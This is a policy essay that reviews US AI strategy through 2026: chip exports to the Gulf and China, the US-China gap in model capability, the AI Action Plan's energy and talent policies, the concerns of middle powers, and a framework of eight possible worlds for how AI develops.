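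Construction is still far behind the announcements. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy about 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts, starting late that year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. That is about a sixth of the power of the 500-megawatt Saudi data centre that Elon Musk had announced with Humain a year earlier. Nvidia insisted that the Iran war had not changed its plans for the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

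The war was an early test of the warning about autocratic hosts, and the UAE moved closer to Washington. That is encouraging for Benaim, but it is weak evidence of how the UAE would act in a future quarrel between the two governments. The more immediate uncertainty is in Washington, where Hancock reports that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 gave lawmakers a new argument for bills to tighten chip controls. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive.

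### Sales to China

Chips sold to the Gulf could reach China indirectly, and the administration also decided to allow some direct sales to China. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits for China. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Buchanan and Collins attribute the reversal to heavy industry lobbying and predict that such moves "will almost certainly accelerate Chinese AI development". They argue that China has plenty of technical talent, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and gives its AI companies extensive state support. Its "one devastating disadvantage" is that it cannot make advanced chips in large quantities. Buying more of these chips should therefore help China more than almost any other purchase. Buchanan's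 client Anthropic has a stake in this question, though that does not affect whether the argument is sound. Farrell names Anthropic's founder, Dario Amodei, among the leading supporters of chip controls.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Kahl responded the next month in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, writing that the administration believed selling "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead at the frontier. This is the same argument Sacks made for chip sales to the Gulf, applied to China, the United States' main rival.

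Kahl warns that selling the H200 to China could divide the market, but does not predict that it would put China ahead. American companies would continue to lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would have enough compute to spread slightly weaker and much cheaper technology around the world, and to build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. The policy could then preserve the American lead in the most advanced AI but fail at what Sacks most wanted, which was to make the rest of the world depend on American technology.

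For months hardly any chips arrived. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American controls were only part of the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company had an American licence, which James understands to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the home market.

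This weakens Sacks's argument as applied to China. Lock-in requires a customer willing to become dependent, and Beijing wants to be self-sufficient in chips. It can let in enough H200s to relieve its worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A Gulf state with no chip industry to protect has much less reason to limit imports, so the argument is considerably stronger there.

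American caution does not explain the low number of deliveries. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) describes confidential records that a Republican-led House committee released in November. Over six months from December 2025, American companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups, and Kessler's bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approved buyers included some that the Pentagon believed had links to the Chinese army. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

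### Rare earths and the limits of American leverage

Farrell and Abraham Newman question whether Washington is free to choose how many chips to sell, as both sides have so far assumed. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, the September/October 2025 cover essay of Foreign Affairs, they argue that the United States is no longer the only country with chokepoints, meaning goods or networks that others need and cannot easily replace.

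China's most important chokepoint is rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for them and could use American industry's dependence on them as leverage. China could stop American factories by withholding these metals, so Washington has to weigh each new chip restriction against the likely retaliation. Farrell and Newman write that the United States was already withdrawing some of its threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of its economy. The H20 reversal of July 2025 fits this pattern, although lobbying would also explain it.

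Farrell writes that Biden's officials were wrong to assume America held all the good cards, but that throwing away the cards it does hold is "much worse". He and Newman want the government to rebuild its expertise and plan for a long contest in which several countries can hurt each other, not to give up the controls. They accuse Trump of doing the reverse by pursuing short-term deals and gutting the agencies that analyse such problems. If Kessler did hurry his staff through licences for companies with suspected army links, that is the kind of weakness they had in mind.

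Farrell also doubted that AGI was near, so he thought the whole bet on chips was unsound. AI's progress in 2026 has made this doubt harder to maintain. But the point about chokepoints holds either way, because a country close to AGI would still need magnets.

### The gap between American and Chinese models in 2026

If chip policy matters as much as these writers think, it should eventually affect how far China's models trail America's. In mid-2025 Sacks put the gap at "maybe" three to six months, PC Gamer reported. The White House clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were still years behind. That July, the think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that the gap in capabilities should widen if technical trends held and the chip controls increasingly hindered China.

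The gap does not seem to have widened. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That is at the low end of Sacks's range, but Sacks was giving a rough impression, so comparing the two figures cannot establish whether China gained ground in between. The figures also do not refute CNAS, which had assumed that controls would constrain China more, because the administration loosened them instead.

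Washington relaxed the controls and China kept up, so Buchanan and Collins's forecast at first looks better, but the timing does not support a large role for the H200. Hardly any H200s had reached China by July 2026, and a company needs months to install chips and train a model on them. H20s may have contributed, as may chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, which are not counted in figures for deliveries to the mainland.

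American officials stress a different cause, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's explanation suits an administration that has approved almost 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers, because it puts the blame on something other than those chips, but it may still be largely correct. If it is, chip controls would slow China less than their supporters hope, because a developer can copy some of what an American company used far more compute to learn.

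There is more evidence for Kahl's divided market. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier and the best Chinese one about three. A company in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants a capable model to download and run itself therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese one, even if its data centre uses Nvidia chips. But Chinese developers gained this lead with very few H200s, so the sales that worried Kahl probably didn't cause it.

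## The AI Action Plan: what it would take to win, and whether anyone can

The AI Action Plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race", and its introduction compares the contest with the space race, which had one winner and a finish line on the Moon. Several Foreign Affairs essayists thought the United States could be first to build the most powerful AI and still lose to China. Others doubted that the AI race had a finish line.

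### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Apart from the race to the bottom on safety, Kahl and Mitre describe four races that the United States should try to win. One is the race to invent AGI. American companies led it in mid-2025, partly because of the chip controls, but Chinese models were only months behind. Kahl and Mitre think that being first may not be decisive as frontier models become easier to get, and that whoever uses the technology best will win.

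Kahl and Mitre think the United States is much weaker in the other three races, which are about using AI. In national security, American agencies lacked early access to new models, bought slowly and resisted changing how they worked, while the Chinese state requires civilian companies to support the military. In the economy, American companies excel at software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and was early to build "dark factories", which run nonstop without workers. China also sees automation as an answer to its ageing workforce, whereas Americans fear mass unemployment. In the race to supply the world's AI infrastructure, American companies invest mostly in rich countries, while China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to the many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that American companies neglect. Sacks was referring to this last race when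 he said that winning meant 80 percent of the world using American technology.

A lead in invention does not carry over to the other races, because each depends on things a better model cannot supply. The Pentagon needs faster purchasing, a factory needs robots and people who can install them, and a poor country's government may need a loan. Kahl and Mitre therefore propose tax credits and grants for AI in industry, retraining for displaced workers, and public finance for data centres in developing countries.

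*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, which Horowitz and Plumb published in August 2025, some months after their Foreign Affairs essay *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, makes the military case that "the real U.S.-China AI race is about adoption". Weeks after the Action Plan appeared, the Pentagon had moved its chief AI office out of the senior leadership and into the research department. Horowitz and Plumb feared that the military would conclude AI was still an experiment, and that new tools would have to go through the slow ordinary budget process. They credit the office with a command-and-control programme in which soldiers worked directly with engineers. The programme produced a usable first version in 18 months, which went into use worldwide six months later. Plumb used to run the office, so she is not a neutral judge of its demotion. Pentagon officials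 said the move would speed adoption and add no bureaucracy.

Horowitz and Plumb also deny that the military must choose between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly. One reason, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that soldiers will not use systems they do not trust, so gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption as well as endanger lives.

The administration had already accepted much of this argument. The Action Plan identifies "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck. It directs federal agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit, and calls for regular comparisons of AI adoption by the American military and its rivals. The objection therefore applies less to the plan's contents than to its talk of dominance and to what the Pentagon did next.

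### Electricity, researchers and secrets

Buchanan and Collins complain instead that Trump has made electricity and foreign talent scarcer after saying the right things about both. American companies built modern AI with little government help, but they now need power, foreign workers and protection from spies, and Washington controls much of the supply.

They cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. Data centres could take up to 12 percent of American electricity production that year. The United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020, then more than 100 gigawatts of capacity after Biden took office and subsidised clean energy. In July 2025, the month the Action Plan was released, Trump signed a budget law that, together with executive actions, gutted key parts of Biden's programme, including transmission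 projects.

The plan's defenders can answer that permits were the real obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) warns that China has far fewer bottlenecks in power and transmission, and could leap ahead if it caught up in chips. The paper therefore welcomes the plan's faster environmental reviews and offer of federal land. Buchanan and Collins also complain about long waits to connect to the grid and environmental assessments that take years. They favour some of the same power sources as the plan, such as advanced geothermal and nuclear.

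But power lines need funding as well as permits. New reactors are also unlikely to supply much electricity by 2028, so the cuts to clean energy and transmission hurt most in the years that Anthropic's estimate covers. Still, Buchanan and Collins overstate China's advantage when they compare the 90 gigawatts of clean capacity it has installed in some months with what American AI needs, because solar panels and wind turbines reach full output only part of the time, while data centres run day and night.

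On talent, Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. Before Trump's second term, 70 percent of students in American AI graduate programmes also came from abroad, and most such students have historically stayed. In September 2025 the administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the type skilled foreign workers most often use. Buchanan and Collins also cite a preliminary forecast that international enrolment at American universities would fall by 30 to 40 percent that year.

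The $100,000 H-1B visa fee was narrower than the essays suggest. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee*, it applied to new petitions for workers outside the United States, which probably spared many foreign graduates already in the country. A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the fee was an unlawful tax, and JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to revive it the following month. A leading AI company could afford the fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university laboratory or a new company might not. Losing students who chose another country is more likely to do lasting damage, because a court ruling does not bring them back.

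Buchanan and Collins think spies have most to gain from stealing model weights, which would save a Chinese company the cost of training. Algorithmic tricks that let developers do more with the same chips are also valuable, especially to a country short of chips. Buchanan and Collins want the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts, advise companies on security and help them vet foreign recruits. Heavy-handed vetting could drive away the researchers they want to attract.

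The Action Plan makes one recommendation on preventing the theft of AI models, which is that security agencies work with developers to protect their innovations. In expert reactions published with colleagues, Jessica Brandt praises the aim but finds few specifics. She adds that investing billions in data centres and tightening chip controls will do little good if Beijing can steal the trained models.

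### The bargain and the railroads

In return for this help, Buchanan and Collins want the companies to supply the military and intelligence agencies with frontier systems, send experts to help install them, and work more closely with CAISI on testing. They call this exchange a grand bargain. As a warning, they cite the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany mastered first, with terrible results for France in 1940.

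Anthropic had already done much of what the bargain asks. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Later talks failed because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American firm, and Anthropic sued.

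Buchanan and Collins had written that limits on surveillance and human rights abuses were essential to earning developers' trust, and the dispute supports them. But it also exposes a gap in their proposal. They expect "constant renegotiation" between companies and the state but do not say who should decide when a company and the president disagree about how to use a model.

They suggest that AI should perhaps develop as American railroads did in the 1800s. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government handled laws and permits and set safety requirements for track gauges, air brakes and car couplings. The comparison works well for public support and, if anything, understates it, because Congress also gave railroad companies more than 100 million acres of public land.

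The railroad comparison works less well for safety. Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, about two decades after inventors had patented them, and thousands of railway workers died or suffered injuries in the meantime. The AI testing that Buchanan and Collins favour is voluntary, but the history of the railroads suggests that companies may be slow to adopt expensive safety measures until the government forces them to. A twenty-year delay would be much more dangerous with a technology that might let one user cause a catastrophe.

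### Two leaders and no winner

Buchanan and Collins still think the United States can win, but in *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl doubts that either the United States or China will. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about ten percent, which lets the Americans train larger models and serve many more customers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

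Yet this advantage has produced a surprisingly small lead in models. Kahl writes that the best American and Chinese systems already differ only slightly at everyday work such as translation, routine programming and customer service. Brookings adds that China's policymakers and AI industry care less about AGI than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with the United States ahead in frontier models and China in cheaper technology and robots. The space race also had different leaders in different fields, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit.

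The plan's defenders can reasonably reply that the introduction's claim is about ecosystems and standards, and that a single software supplier has sometimes come close to taking the whole market. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), though critical of the plan, compares its export strategy with the long dominance of Microsoft Office. Kahl's argument is therefore stronger for models, which rivals can match within months, than for platforms that customers find hard to leave. But China is large enough to sustain its own platform, so one supplier is unlikely to take the whole world market.

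Kahl concludes that Washington should prepare for a long competition and work with Beijing on shared risks. The administration has since moved in that direction. Liu and Widder wrote in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Trump and Xi were expected to continue their dialogue on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026.

### The countries in between

If two countries lead, the rest must decide whose technology to depend on. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) say the United States and China together have 90 percent of computing power, somewhat above Kahl's total of about 80. Either figure leaves little for everyone else. Winter-Levy and Leicht worry most about "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which are rich or capable enough to use AI widely but cannot build frontier systems alone. These countries will suffer AI-enabled crime and job losses whether or not they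 share in the benefits, and they have little influence over the companies involved.

Their access is also insecure. Each query to a frontier model usually runs on infrastructure that American companies control, and Washington can restrict it. Winter-Levy and Leicht see three ways to respond, all of them risky:

- A country can ally itself closely with one great power, as Britain is doing with the United States, but it then suffers badly if its patron cuts it off.
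- It can court both, as Malaysia does, but this works only while the two powers keep their markets open.
- It can try to build its own frontier models, as France says it will, but an underfunded attempt could leave it with expensive systems that few customers want.

Whichever it chooses, a middle power needs something the great powers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the best example, because every advanced chip factory depends on its machines and continuing expertise. Training data is a weaker asset, since a country may lose its leverage once it sells the data.

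The administration's answer to these countries is a complete export package of American chips, models and applications. Jonathan Hillman, another Council on Foreign Relations expert, makes a good argument for it. He says Huawei keeps winning foreign customers despite security concerns because it sells everything together, so the United States needs an equivalent package that includes finance. Kahl and Mitre propose a similar remedy for the countries that American companies neglect. Hillman would focus the programme more narrowly on emerging markets, and worries that the many agencies involved will slow it down.

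Chatham House objects that such packages make partners dependent on the United States. Winter-Levy and Leicht want American exports to succeed, so their criticism is harder for the administration to dismiss. They welcome the export orders and Pax Silica, an initiative that gives allies American technology in return for contributions to the chip supply chain. But they argue that allies will commit only if Washington stops using access to that technology as leverage in unrelated disputes. In December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June 2026 gave allies another reason to be cautious.

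Open-weight models offer some protection, because a government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them on its own chips, at least until the model becomes outdated. This qualifies Winter-Levy and Leicht's claim that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled". The plan's drafters saw open models as a strategic opportunity, and the Foundation for American Innovation praises them for recognising the value of these models to researchers, small businesses and agencies with sensitive data. Chatham House thinks countries like Britain could build their own products on American open models without upsetting Washington. By December 2026, however, the best open-weight model was still Chinese, so the plan had not yet achieved its aim of American leadership in open models.

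### Eight possible worlds

Many of these disagreements come from different expectations about AI. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman try to make those expectations explicit with three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it stay uneven and level off for a time? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate others? Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

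| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first, with the tightest export controls |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep racing while building defences against AI-enabled attacks |
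| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences and safeguards |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and industry, and spread AI early |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

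Much of the Action Plan suits World Seven. Rivals in that world soon copy any breakthrough, so secrecy achieves little and investors hesitate to fund research. The United States still has to keep pace with China to protect its networks and armed forces, but lasting influence comes from getting its systems into use around the world. Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington finance data centres and networks abroad and release or widely license safe versions of important models. Sacks's case for selling chips also fits this world well, since export controls would help less and might even get in the way.

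If superintelligence is possible, World Seven becomes World Three, and the same policy looks much more dangerous. Copying is still easy, so terrorists and rogue states may obtain extraordinarily powerful systems. Sullivan and Feldman would keep the United States racing but put far more effort into cyber and biological defences and into working with China to keep the technology from irresponsible users. Chip controls could still gain time, unless China had developed good enough chips of its own. If superintelligence is possible and copying is hard, the result is World One, where selling advanced chips to China could give away a decisive lead.

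Kahl's forecast also depends on these assumptions. Two countries can lead in different fields for a long time if AI progress is limited or rivals can copy it. But Sullivan and Feldman note that some people expect self-improving AI to extend its own lead until nobody can catch up. A country with such a system might also use it to design better robots and factories, and so extend its lead in invention to those fields. The small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 suggests that copying is still fairly easy, but AI's rapid progress that year makes it riskier to plan only for futures without superintelligence.

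Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then consider what the policy would do in the most dangerous of the other worlds. They also ask which policies Washington could reverse. It could tighten chip controls again but not recover chips already sold, and it could not recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

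The essay does not give odds for its eight worlds, so officials who expect a plateau and officials who expect superintelligence will still disagree about chips and open models. But it lists energy and talent, including foreign talent, among the few priorities that hold in most of the worlds. The administration's cuts to energy programmes and barriers to foreign researchers are therefore harder to defend than its export policy, which at least makes sense in some of the worlds.
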